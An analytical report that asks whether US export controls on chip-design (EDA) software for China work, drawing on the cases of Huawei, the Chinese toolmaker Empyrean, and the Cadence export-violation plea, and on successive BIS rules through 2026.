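# Do US export controls on chip-design software for China work?

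## What chip-design software does and how the United States controls it

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design, simulate and check a chip before a factory makes it. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply most of it. Synopsys and Cadence are American companies, and Siemens EDA is an American business, formerly Mentor Graphics, that the German group Siemens bought in 2017. China's chip designers depend on these suppliers much as designers elsewhere do. Since 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has restricted what the three suppliers may sell to certain Chinese companies and for certain kinds of chip. One aim is to limit China's supply of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence. In May 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to all of China, but it withdrew that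 extension on 2 July.

Three companies' experiences are most relevant to whether the policy works. Huawei lost legal access to American EDA in 2019 but kept designing chips. Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, sells substitutes for American tools. Synopsys was one of the American suppliers that had to stop selling to China in 2025 and then resumed sales.

### From specification to factory

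A chip begins as a specification of what it must compute, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn this into code at the register transfer level (RTL), which describes how signals move between the circuit's small storage elements and what logic acts on them. EDA tools simulate the RTL to find errors and convert it into a network of logic gates. In the next stage, physical design, the tools place every gate on the silicon, build the network that distributes the clock signal, route the wires, and check that signals arrive on time and that power stays within limits. The result is a layout file, usually in GDSII format. The foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms, uses that file to prepare the photomasks that print the circuit.

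Nobody could do this by hand for a chip with tens of billions of transistors. *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (Jan-Peter Kleinhans, 2022) counts more than 40 steps in the process and notes that designers regularly mix tools from several vendors. A set of tools that covers every step is called a "full flow". The big three also license ready-made circuit blocks, called design IP, so that designers don't have to draw a memory interface, for example, from scratch.

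Physical design ties a chip to one factory. The foundry supplies a process design kit (PDK), a set of files with the rules and physical characteristics of one manufacturing process, such as N5 at TSMC in Taiwan. The tools use the PDK to predict how the circuit will behave and to check that the factory can print it. Engineers who switch foundries can reuse much of the RTL but not the layout, so they have to repeat the physical design with the new foundry's PDK.

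Foundries also keep revising their PDKs. *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, by Richardson and Aarne, estimates from four Chinese writers' accounts that a new version comes out about once a month on average, and reports that a foundry generally supports only the latest one. A designer with an old or pirated copy of the tools therefore falls behind what the foundry supports. This applies to foundries that care about piracy, as Richardson and Aarne say TSMC does. A Chinese foundry with its own reasons to help a Chinese customer might be more accommodating.

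### Why three firms dominate

Kleinhans put the big three's share of world EDA revenue at more than 75 per cent, and cited earlier studies that put their share of the Chinese market at 90 per cent. They are the only companies whose tools cover the full design flow for all types of chip. The EDA market is small. Its sales, including design IP, were $13 billion in 2021, compared with more than $100 billion for chip-making equipment.

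High development costs explain much of the concentration. EDA suppliers typically spend more than 35 per cent of revenue on research and development, which only a large customer base can fund. Engineers are also reluctant to learn a complex new program, and foundries may well prefer a short list of vendors because they have to work closely with each one to represent a new process accurately in its software. The big three have also bought many smaller firms. Synopsys alone had made more than 100 acquisitions of companies, business units or technologies by 2022.

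In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Reinsch and Junusova found that the United States still dominated EDA but that its market share was slowly declining. The EDA industry's trade body helped pay for the report.

### EDA as a chokepoint

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the chips it needs, or the means of making them. The United States began with the chips, barring exports of the most powerful AI processors to China in October 2022. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated its reason for also controlling the means of making them, which is that a country that cannot buy such chips may learn to make them.

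An EDA cut-off affects the design stage of that effort. A Chinese company without current tools needs more time and more engineers for each design. It may end up with a chip that is slower or uses more power, or with a layout that the foundry will not accept. The effect on computing power is indirect. It is also delayed, because a cut-off affects new designs first, and a foundry can keep making chips from a finished layout for years.

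Kleinhans described the perfect chokepoint as an indispensable product that very few companies control, in a market that newcomers can hardly enter. His example was the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes and which took ASML and some 5,000 suppliers most of two decades to develop. He thought EDA was similar enough that the United States and its allies could use it to hold back Chinese chip design in the medium term. He judged it "highly unlikely" that a Chinese firm would offer a competitive full set of design tools for cutting-edge logic chips within the decade.

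The PDK was part of his reasoning. US controls on factory equipment were meant to keep Chinese foundries on older processes. Chinese toolmakers would then need to partner with TSMC or Samsung to develop software for anything below 14 nanometres (nm), and Washington could easily block such partnerships. (Nanometre figures name generations of manufacturing process, or "nodes"; a smaller number means a more advanced one.) This part of his argument is weaker now because SMIC, China's leading foundry, has since made 7 nm chips for Huawei, which gave Chinese toolmakers an advanced process at home.

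Kleinhans also contrasted EDA with factory equipment. He wrote that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel ran cutting-edge logic factories, while "countless" companies designed chips, among them Amazon, BMW, Google and Tesla. He used this to argue for public support of open-source EDA, which would help small designers working with older processes. The difference also matters for enforcement, because a lithography machine is a large object that goes to one of a few known buildings, while EDA is downloaded by many customers. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reports that an industry working group told BIS that year that the big three had roughly 5,000 to 10,000 customers worldwide.

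In April 2021 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Michael McCaul asked the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, to require a licence for every sale of EDA software to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published their letter under the title *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*. They cited a Washington Post report about Phytium, an ostensibly civilian Chinese company that had bought American EDA software and used it to design chips for supercomputers at a military centre for hypersonic weapons research. The centre had been under US export restrictions for more than two decades. Cotton and McCaul concluded that blacklisting companies one at a time could not work, because any Chinese firm that took state money could be made to do the blacklisted firm's job.

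Whether the aim is a narrow control or the full ban that Cotton and McCaul wanted, success depends on four conditions:

1. **Access can be cut off.** Vendors and officials must be able to keep the software from the companies they mean to stop, including those that buy through intermediaries.
2. **Copies already held lose their value.** If a company can design good chips for years with the version it has, refusing it the next version achieves little.
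3. **No substitute arrives in time.** Chinese tools must stay far enough behind, for long enough, to make a difference to the supply of AI chips.
4. **The cost is bearable and the threat is believed.** Lost Chinese sales must not eat too far into the research budgets that keep American tools ahead, and China must expect Washington to keep a ban in place once it has imposed one.

Huawei's history tests access and the value of old copies. Empyrean's tests substitution, and that of Synopsys tests cost and credibility.

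### The GAAFET control of 2022

The Entity List is the oldest control still in use against a major Chinese designer. This BIS register lists organisations to which exporters may not send controlled US goods and software without a licence. BIS added Huawei in 2019, which cut off its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon.

The next control covered a technology instead of a company. In December 2021 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control EDA software for chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs). A transistor's gate switches the current in a channel. In a GAAFET the gate surrounds the channel completely, so it can still control the current at sizes where the previous design, the FinFET, begins to fail. BIS regards this design as key to nodes of 3 nm and below.

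BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) put the agreement into US law in August 2022, and the EDA part took effect on 14 October. The control covers software "specially designed" for developing integrated circuits with any GAAFET structure, if it is also specially designed either for taking a design from RTL to GDSII or for optimising power or timing. Exporters need a licence to send this software to China and a number of other countries, with or without a foundry's PDK.

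The phrase "specially designed" was the weak point. Vendors generally write one program for both FinFETs and GAAFETs, which share much of the same code, and the PDK supplies the details of the transistor. BIS conceded in the rule that the requirement "can be difficult to ascertain in specific ECAD software" (ECAD, electronic computer-aided design, is the regulators' name for EDA). It asked industry which features were particularly suited to GAAFET circuits.

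Export Compliance Daily reported that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens jointly asked how the term applied to software that is also commonly used to design chips without GAAFETs, which they called a "binary and threshold question". Synopsys separately asked BIS to confirm that EDA software could be "released" from the control under two paragraphs of the general definition, which roughly exempt items that also serve uncontrolled products. A generous reading of those paragraphs would leave little software under control. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, pointed out that the European Union has no standard definition of the term, so each member state can interpret it differently.

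According to Richardson and Aarne, the vendors used the ambiguity to adjust their tools until they complied, and kept selling Chinese engineers similar versions without the GAAFET capability. Richardson and Aarne name no products, so it is hard to judge how widespread this was. These sales did not evade the control, which covered one feature and permitted the sale of software without it. Chinese designers could therefore still buy advanced American tools for chips above 3 nm.

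Kleinhans wrote that the GAAFET control "would most likely be enough" if the goal was only to curb the technical progress of Chinese chip design. His reason was that China accounted for only about 15 per cent of revenue at Cadence and Synopsys, against more than 30 per cent at some American makers of factory equipment. That share helps show what a control would cost the vendors, but it is weak evidence of how far one would hold China back. His judgement is more persuasive for the long run, when every leading chip will use GAAFETs, than for the supply of AI chips in the years just after 2022. Nvidia's H100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, is built from FinFETs, so a Chinese company could design a chip of that class with tools that the GAAFET rule did not cover.

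### The layers added since

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to software for chips closer to those China could make. The new rule covers EDA for packaging several chips or chiplets in one device, if the software supports complex three-dimensional floorplans and simulates signal degradation and electromagnetic interference. AI processors depend on such packaging to join logic to fast memory. The rule also covers EDA for multipatterning, which means printing one layer in several passes so that a factory can make advanced chips on older lithography machines. Computational lithography software is controlled too, because it corrects mask patterns so that those machines can print finer features.

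Another provision requires a licence for any EDA tool, or for process-simulation software (TCAD), but only if the exporter knows that the customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China. For logic chips, "advanced-node" means about 16 or 14 nm and below, so the provision covers far more designs than the GAAFET rule. It does not cover Chinese designs that a foundry outside China will make.

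BIS also restricted software that companies had already bought. Vendors usually sell EDA for a fixed term and issue a software key that unlocks it. The 2024 rule gives the key the same classification as the program, so a company on the Entity List cannot lawfully renew even a tool it bought before it was listed. BIS added Empyrean to the list on the same day as the rule. But controlling keys works only on users who need one. The working group that commented on the GAAFET rule had already warned BIS that pirated software keeps all its essential capabilities and that its users may ignore export rules.

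The broadest and shortest-lived layer of controls began in May 2025, when BIS sent the big three letters requiring a licence for common EDA software whenever a party to the sale was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis's (2025) summary of company filings. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July.

The older controls remained in force. At a June 2026 webinar held by the industry's trade body (ESD Alliance, 2026), lawyers from Covington listed as current the controls on GAAFET, packaging and multipatterning, the rule on advanced-node designs for Chinese factories, and the restrictions on listed companies and military users. They also advised vendors that providing software as a service does not inherently involve an export, although a download may. A customer who runs EDA on a vendor's servers may therefore fall outside some of the rules that would apply to the same program on its own machines.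 But a vendor that hosts the software can see who is using it and can switch it off.

### Controlling who may have chips made

The United States can also control access to chip factories instead of the software. Richardson and Aarne suspected that losing access to factories had caused much of the damage that analysts attributed to EDA bans. Every EDA ban up to the time they wrote had come with controls on hardware, and Huawei in particular had lost TSMC's manufacturing services. Cotton and McCaul wanted both licences for EDA and a rule that any factory in the world using American tools must get a licence before making a chip at 14 nm or below for a Chinese company.

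US policy has moved a long way towards that second request. In 2020 BIS extended its controls to foreign factories that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. In 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS widened its rules to cover Chinese design firms that use American EDA, which observers saw as an attempt to stop those firms from sending advanced designs to foundries abroad.

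In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof for foundries and packaging companies that export advanced logic chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, BIS presumes that a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled chip for data centres. The foundry therefore does not have to guess what an unfamiliar customer intends. BIS left three ways to overcome the presumption.

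BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, narrows those routes for designers in countries that need a licence to buy advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the routes still open to a designer depend on where it or its ultimate parent company is based. BIS wants oversight of companies from those countries when they seek advanced production in third countries. The rule's other main changes concern data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, licences for chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and the formal repeal of an earlier worldwide chip-licensing scheme. Its summary contains no new control on EDA.

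It follows from Kleinhans's contrast that factory controls are easier to enforce. BIS has to watch a handful of advanced foundries instead of thousands of software customers, and each foundry receives the layout file and knows which process it will use. A Chinese designer who buys or copies an American tool may still find no foreign foundry willing to make the chip. These controls do little to stop a designer whose foundry is in China. For such designers, the United States has to rely on its restrictions on factory equipment and on whatever effect the EDA controls have. The most important such company is Huawei, which turned to SMIC after losing TSMC.

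## Huawei: how a blacklisted company kept designing chips

In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor that its subsidiary HiSilicon had designed, the Kirin 9000S. SMIC made the chip on its second-generation 7 nm process, according to *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them. Huawei had lost legal access to American chip-design software more than four years earlier, so its engineers must have found advanced design tools elsewhere or kept the ones they had.

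Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, said that examining the chip cannot establish whether Huawei designed it with Chinese tools or with foreign ones obtained illicitly. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, published his remarks in October 2023. In other comments, reproduced in Slashdot's *Huawei's New SoC Features Processor Cores Designed In-House*, he thought it more likely that the Chinese had developed their own tools. Huawei itself claimed only that its in-house tools could design chips as advanced as 14 nm, TechCentral reported.

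Richardson and Aarne, who also wrote after the chip appeared, assume that Huawei used American software and consider three ways it could have done so. They think purchases through shell companies are the most likely, followed by gaps in the rules (including licences that predate the rules), and then piracy.

### Shell companies, piracy and old licences

The shell-company explanation rests on how little BIS can do about such companies. Richardson and Aarne write that a buyer can set one up within days, while officials may take years to shut it down. BIS has a small budget, and the databases its staff use to spot suspicious activity crash routinely. The two examples are weaker evidence, because neither shows software reaching Huawei. Huawei tried to share EDA licences through a joint development project with STMicroelectronics but failed. Richardson and Aarne also mention speculation that Synopsys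 set up a Chinese joint venture in 2019 so that it could plausibly deny selling to listed companies.

Piracy means defeating the check that stops a program from running without a valid licence. Richardson and Aarne say that a company called InnoGrit hacked the licence keys of Synopsys, one of the largest vendors. But they doubt that Huawei did the same, partly because Huawei sells abroad, where a vendor could sue it. That risk is real for a phone sold in Europe but smaller for a chip that Huawei makes and sells in China.

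Reinsch and Junusova quote a much-repeated estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of all EDA use relies on pirated licences, but give no date for it. It comes from the anti-piracy committee of the vendors' trade body, the Electronic Design Automation Consortium, which has since renamed itself the ESD Alliance, so the estimate is probably quite old. It covers the whole world and every kind of tool, including simple ones that are easier to copy, so it can't be used to judge how much advanced Chinese design relies on piracy.

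Huawei may also have relied on old software licences, since a customer that signed a contract before a ban may be able to keep using the software until the term ends. One of Richardson and Aarne's sources puts the usual term at one year and another at three. Even a three-year licence signed just before Huawei's listing in May 2019 would have expired more than a year before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. Richardson and Aarne also report a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the 2022 controls. The timing is odd, because American vendors had needed a BIS licence to sell to Huawei since 2019.

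Reinsch and Junusova's account fits the dates better. They write that Huawei and HiSilicon bought a significant number of ten-year licences for tools that support designs down to 7 nm, but they do not say when or from which vendors. If Huawei signed before its listing, the licences could last until about 2029, and the Kirin 9000S could be explained without smuggling or piracy. This seems at least as likely as the shell companies that Richardson and Aarne put first, although it rests on one statement in one report.

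In that case, Huawei lost the service that normally comes with a licence. Reinsch and Junusova say that Chinese companies under sanctions can keep using tools they have already bought but receive no software updates or technical support. Updates correct errors and add functions for new manufacturing processes. Support gives a customer access to the vendor's engineers, who know how to use the tools on difficult layouts. A large company can do some of this work itself, but doing so takes engineers away from designing chips.

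### How quickly old tools go stale

The argument that pirating chip-design software is not worthwhile depends on the foundry's licence checks. According to the Chinese writers whom Richardson and Aarne cite, the foundry verifies the customer's software licence with each PDK update, roughly once a month. A pirate would have to get past the check every time, and updates come more often at advanced nodes. An out-of-date copy would produce errors when the foundry verified the design, which would expose the pirate. Richardson and Aarne therefore estimate that piracy by individuals stops at about 28 nm, but they leave open that a company with Huawei's resources could use pirated software at smaller nodes.

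All this assumes that the foundry wants to catch software pirates, and SMIC has much less reason to do so than TSMC. Huawei is a major customer, and *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions* reports that observers believe Huawei helped SMIC advance its manufacturing processes. SMIC has also been on the Entity List since December 2020, so it has its own trouble getting current American tools. It could keep its PDKs compatible with the software versions that it and Huawei already have, and leave out any check that would block their use. Nobody has documented such an arrangement, but the staleness argument doesn't rule it out.

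Even with SMIC's cooperation, old design software works only if it has the functions to apply the rules in SMIC's process design kit (PDK). If SMIC introduces a process that needs functions the old version lacks, Huawei has to write them itself or find another tool. How fast Huawei's tools become outdated therefore depends on how fast SMIC's processes change. US controls on factory equipment are meant to slow that change. Where they succeed, they also keep Huawei's old software useful for longer, which weakens the controls on design software.

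There is some evidence on how much Huawei's design tools, whatever they were, held it back. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* compared a processor core in the Kirin 9000S with the same core, licensed from the British company Arm, in a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a more advanced process. Performance and power consumption were effectively equal. Because both companies started from the same core, any difference had to come from physical design and manufacturing, and Qualcomm could buy the latest American tools for its physical design.

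SemiAnalysis attributed the result partly to Samsung's poor yield and SMIC's good yield, so it is hard to isolate the software's contribution. We also can't infer much about a large AI processor from one core in a phone chip. A shortage of good tools would first increase the number of engineers or the time needed to design a chip, and neither can be measured from the finished product. Still, outdated software did not result in a visibly poor 7 nm chip in 2023.

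TSMC's vigilance may also be less of an obstacle than the argument implies. Reinsch and Junusova report that in October 2024 a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, suggested that TSMC had probably made it and that a Chinese design company, Xiamen Sophgo, was involved in the order. The companies denied the allegations. If the allegations are true, a Huawei design reached TSMC under another company's name. An unlisted company can hold a genuine, up-to-date EDA licence, so a licence check would find nothing wrong. BIS's newer foundry rules, tightened again in November 2026, target such orders.

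### The leaks on record

Reinsch and Junusova name several Chinese buyers that obtained American EDA software through third parties. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a defence electronics group under US restrictions, bought circuit-design systems through distributors in Hong Kong. Another CETC subsidiary bought tools for optimising power. In 2021 a Beijing distributor sold an American partner's software to Qilu University of Technology, which controls a supercomputing centre in Jinan. The arms manufacturer Norinco bought EDA software through intermediaries in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands.

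These examples suggest that the route exists but give little indication of its size. Reinsch and Junusova report no values or product versions and date only the Qilu sale, and none of the buyers is Huawei. Their more general passages on shell companies and piracy closely follow Richardson and Aarne, so these passages don't provide independent support. They repeat the monthly PDK updates, the 28 nm limit, the failed project with STMicroelectronics and the conclusion that controls will inconvenience Chinese chip development more than stop it.

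The report's funding is another reason to treat it with care. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, which make semiconductor equipment, paid for it together with the EDA trade body. All three have a commercial interest in selling to China, so a finding that controls leak and encourage Chinese rivals suits them. The finding could still be true, and vendors gain nothing from stories about their software reaching Norinco.

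The best evidence of leakage comes from a criminal case against Cadence, one of the big three. On 28 July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls through sales to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which reports to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put NUDT on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that BIS believed were used for nuclear weapons work. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to NUDT, under the university's alias Central South CAD Center, until September 2020.

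BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 unlawful transactions worth $45.3 million. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* counts at least 59 exports. Software sales made up less than 6 per cent of the value in BIS's list. About 70 per cent was hardware, sold or lent, and most of the rest was design IP. EDA hardware includes emulators, large machines that run a chip's design before a factory makes the chip.

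An emulator is much easier to trace than a download because somebody has to deliver and install it. Cadence's engineers did so on the university's campus, and one technician described the site as a military base. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had an address on file for the customer that did not exist but closely matched one on the campus. In 2020 a credit manager remarked that there was "literally nothing" about the customer in English, but sales continued. According to the Justice Department, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues in May 2015 to use the English name only for the CAD centre and to write the university's name in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

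The subsidiary's staff provided help as well as products. In a 2019 review of the account, the sales team's strategy included strong support for the physical design of a 7 nm project. A military university that had been on the list for four years was apparently still due to receive the kind of help that Huawei was losing that year.

Cadence's American lawyers froze the account in September 2020. Cadence then agreed to move the customer's contracts to Phytium, the chip designer that Cotton and McCaul cited in their letter the following spring. It transferred software and design IP to Phytium until February 2021, although a Cadence employee had called Phytium and the original customer "the same customer". Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, about a week before BIS listed Phytium too.

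Under the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence accepted a fine of $72.5 million, the forfeiture of $45.3 million and three years' probation. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million. The two agencies credited part of each other's penalties, which reduced the combined total to just over $140 million, about three times the value of the exports. That is a substantial deterrent for a vendor. But the penalties came ten years after the first offences, and by then the university had long been able to use the equipment.

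In the same case, BIS found that Huawei went on downloading Cadence software from 29 May 2019, days after its listing, until 14 April 2021. SMIC did the same for most of 2021, as did Mikron, a Russian chipmaker, in an earlier period. BIS blamed gaps in Cadence's systems and gave no number or value for the downloads. It noted that Cadence had withheld the keys needed to use most of them. Software without a key is of little use unless the customer already has a working key or can bypass the need for one, so this was a smaller leak than the one to the university. But it is the only documented case of American EDA software reaching Huawei after the ban, and Huawei didn't need a shell company to get it.

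Richardson and Aarne describe buyers who evade export controls by hiding from an overstretched regulator. When Cadence sold to the university in Changsha, its own staff knew who the buyer was and concealed it from their compliance department. Some of them earned commission on the sales. A larger budget for BIS would not have uncovered this quickly without better controls inside the company.

### The rule on affiliates

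In September 2025, BIS tried to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extends the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed entities hold a combined stake of at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). Without the rule, the restrictions apply to a subsidiary only after BIS finds it and lists it by name.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In exchange, China suspended export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, a Chinese firm is therefore not off limits just because a listed company owns most of it.

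Even when in force, the rule would cover only some of the routes described above. It would apply to cases like the CETC subsidiaries, where a restricted group buys through companies it owns, but not to an independent distributor in Hong Kong or a front company whose owners have no formal link to Huawei. It also would not have affected the Changsha sales, which were already illegal because the customer was the listed university using a false name.

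### Whether software or hardware did the damage

Richardson and Aarne's main objection to the EDA controls is that software restrictions got credit for harm that hardware restrictions caused. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that the success of the bans on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 inspired the 2022 controls. But the Huawei ban also cut off the company's supply of processors from Intel and AMD.

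The sequence of events supports the view that manufacturing constrained Huawei more than design software did. Huawei lost access to American chip-design software in 2019 and to TSMC in 2020. By 2021, the global market share of HiSilicon, its chip-design subsidiary, had fallen to 3.9 per cent, according to Frost & Sullivan figures reproduced on Slashdot. HiSilicon returned with an advanced phone chip in 2023, once SMIC could make one, although its legal access to American design software had not changed.

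Their example of SMIC, which they say stopped making 14 nm chips within a year of the October 2022 controls because it lacked American equipment, is less convincing. SMIC was making the Kirin 9000S on a more advanced process in that same year, so the equipment controls had evidently not shut down its advanced production.

Defenders of the EDA controls can reply that this history could not have shown whether losing the software hurt Huawei. A designer without a factory has little use for better tools, so the loss of TSMC would have hidden any harm from the loss of EDA. Some of the harm may also be invisible to outsiders, such as delayed projects and the money and engineers that Huawei has put into writing its own tools. The harm should grow, because the ten-year licences cover processes only down to 7 nm and will expire, while SMIC's next processes will need more capable software.

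The reply is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and anyone who makes it concedes that the controls had little measurable effect by 2023. The evidence so far better supports Richardson and Aarne's view of Huawei's first four years on the list. The software ban probably made design slower and more expensive, but it did not keep Huawei from designing a good chip for the best factory it could use.

### Selling the software from the cloud

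If downloads are the problem, vendors could switch to cloud delivery, which keeps the program on a server and lets the customer's engineers use it over the internet. The vendor can check who a customer is before opening an account and then monitor how the account is used. Richardson and Aarne note that this would reveal licence sharing or heavy use from China. The customer would also have no copy to crack or to keep after a ban. The big three all offer some EDA this way already, alongside software that customers install themselves.

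An industry expert whom Richardson and Aarne interviewed doubted this would be enough. A determined buyer can forge identity documents, hide its location with a VPN, and have an intermediary open the account. The expert thought vendors would also have to inspect customers' premises. Richardson and Aarne add that vendors may have a financial incentive to ignore warning signs.

The Cadence case supports this. Cloud delivery would have been awkward for the university, since its site had no internet connection, according to a technician. But customer checks work only if the people doing them do not depend on the sale. An online form would hardly have stopped staff who visited the campus and still hid the customer's identity.

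Richardson and Aarne see a stronger case for requiring cloud delivery only for tools used to design GAAFET chips. When they wrote, Samsung was the only foundry with a working GAAFET process and it had few customers for it, so the checks would have burdened very few companies. They would burden more as other foundries adopt GAAFET.

Cloud delivery would not affect the copies and long licences that Huawei already has. It could also drive away the vendors' honest customers in China. A company that designs its chips on an American server has to trust the vendor with its most valuable files, and it can lose its tools overnight if the US government changes the rules. A Chinese supplier whose software runs on customers' own machines can protect them from both risks, even if its tools are not as good.

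## Empyrean: how fast Chinese tools can replace American ones

The largest such supplier is Empyrean Technology, which Liu Weiping founded in Beijing in 2009 after working on Panda, China's first home-grown EDA tool. It used to be a subsidiary of China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state-owned group, and has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since July 2022. Kleinhans put its 2021 revenue at $84 million and its staff at 687. By June 2026 it had 1,527 employees, about three-quarters of them in research and development.

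BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List on 2 December 2024, which restricted its access to American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Empyrean Technology gives control to CEC after U.S. blacklisting* reports that four directors stepped down that month and that CEC, which owned 34 per cent of the shares, went from two board seats to six of the eleven. Empyrean told shareholders that the effect of the listing would be controllable. Reinsch and Junusova think CEC's links to the government and to other state-owned companies were the reason for the change of control, but are unsure whether those links will produce better software.

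### Single tools and a full flow

Empyrean says its tools support chip designs down to 7 nm. This means a tool can apply the rules of a 7 nm process to its own step of the design. To design an AI processor, engineers need such a tool for every step, and each tool has to pass its results to the next without errors.

Empyrean sells full flows for analog, memory, radio-frequency and flat-panel display circuits, according to *重磅收购！芯片EDA龙头华大九天* (Zhang, 2026), a report in China's *National Business Daily*. All four are "full-custom" designs, in which engineers shape much of the layout themselves. The logic in an AI processor has far too many gates for that, so software has to place and connect them. For digital chips like these, Empyrean lists only "tools", and in October 2026 it told investors that it was still building a full flow.

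Empyrean's range has still grown. A 2020 study by the consultancy Compass Lexecon, which Kleinhans cites, found that Empyrean had a complete set of design tools only for analog chips and hoped to offer one for cutting-edge logic chips by 2030. Cadence commissioned the study and stood to lose Chinese sales if Washington tightened the controls, but the study's description of Empyrean's range matches what Empyrean said later. The 2030 date was a goal, and Empyrean has already missed another goal, to replace foreign EDA tools by 2025.

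Huawei's 14 nm design tools are part of the Tashan Plan, a wider programme to reduce its reliance on American technology. Stewart Randall of Intralink, a consultancy that helps Western technology companies expand in East Asia, wrote on the news site TechNode in July 2025 that Huawei's Kirin and Ascend chips still relied on imported EDA software. That contradicts Hutcheson's guess that the Chinese had developed their own tools for the Kirin 9000S. Randall offers no proof, but his view is consistent with Huawei's modest claims for its own software.

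Dozens of smaller Chinese companies also make EDA tools, and former Synopsys or Cadence managers founded several of them. Primarius, which specialises in part of the flow, earned about half its 2021 revenue abroad. S2C sells chip-prototyping hardware that Kleinhans called globally competitive. UniVista, founded in 2021 by a former president of Synopsys China, had raised more than $404 million by 2022. Randall counted at least 60 Chinese EDA companies, more than in the rest of the world combined. They covered nearly every category of tool, but the tools that had passed customers' trials were mainly for analog chips or older processes.

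### Measures of the gap

Reinsch and Junusova's report gives conflicting figures for the big three's share of the Chinese market, putting it at nearly 70 per cent in one place, over 70 in another and over 80 in a third. It also describes the "over 70" figure as higher than the three companies' global share, which it gives as 78 per cent. The figures for specific years are more useful, and those for 2021 and 2023 come from ICwise, a consultancy in Shanghai.

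| Date | Big three's share of Chinese market | Chinese vendors' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 6.24% | Reinsch and Junusova |
| 2019 | over 90% | – | TechNode |
| 2020 | – | 11.5% | Reinsch and Junusova |
| 2021 | 90% | – | Reinsch and Junusova |
| 2022 | – | 12.5% | Reinsch and Junusova |
| 2023 | about 80% | – | Reinsch and Junusova |
| mid-2025 | about 80% | – | TechNode |

The columns come from inconsistent counts, since the Chinese vendors' 11.5 per cent in 2020 and the big three's 90 per cent a year later add up to more than 100 per cent. But both show a shift towards Chinese suppliers. Chinese vendors gained only one percentage point between 2020 and 2022, so they may not have captured everything the big three lost. Japanese and European companies also sell EDA in China. The government wanted domestic vendors to have 22 per cent of the market by 2025. If Randall's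 figure is right, they missed that target, because all of the big three's competitors together had only about 20 per cent. Empyrean's own share was about 6 per cent in 2024.

Market share is also a poor measure of capability. A Chinese company can win many customers for display or analog tools without making it any easier to design an AI processor. Better evidence comes from a 2023 Chinese industry report, cited by Reinsch and Junusova, which found that domestic tools covered about 70 per cent of EDA categories but that nobody had yet joined them into a complete toolchain.

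The same paper puts Chinese EDA companies' yearly spending on research and development at $270 million, compared with about $4.6 billion for the industry worldwide. It counts 4,500 EDA professionals in China and 43,000 in the world. It gives no year for the spending figures, and the Chinese figure probably understates current spending. Empyrean alone spent CNY 859 million, roughly $120 million, on research and development in 2025. That was 65 per cent of its revenue, a far higher share than the big three spend, but they still spend many times as much because their revenues are so much larger.

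### Forecasts of a full Chinese flow

Kleinhans forecast that no Chinese company would offer a rival set of tools covering the whole chip-design process this decade, largely because Chinese vendors depended on TSMC and Samsung. At the time, Empyrean belonged to TSMC's alliance of design-software suppliers and was an official partner in Samsung's foundry programme. Washington gained more power over that kind of cooperation when it added Empyrean to the Entity List in 2024.

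Kleinhans himself described how a Chinese foundry could reduce that dependence. Chinese customers' share of SMIC's revenue rose from less than half in the first half of 2016 to close to 70 per cent in the first half of 2022. He thought a foundry with mostly Chinese customers would probably be more willing than a foreign one to work with inferior Chinese tools, and that designers might then adopt them too. He expected this on older processes, but SMIC's 7 nm work for Huawei makes it possible on a more advanced process too.

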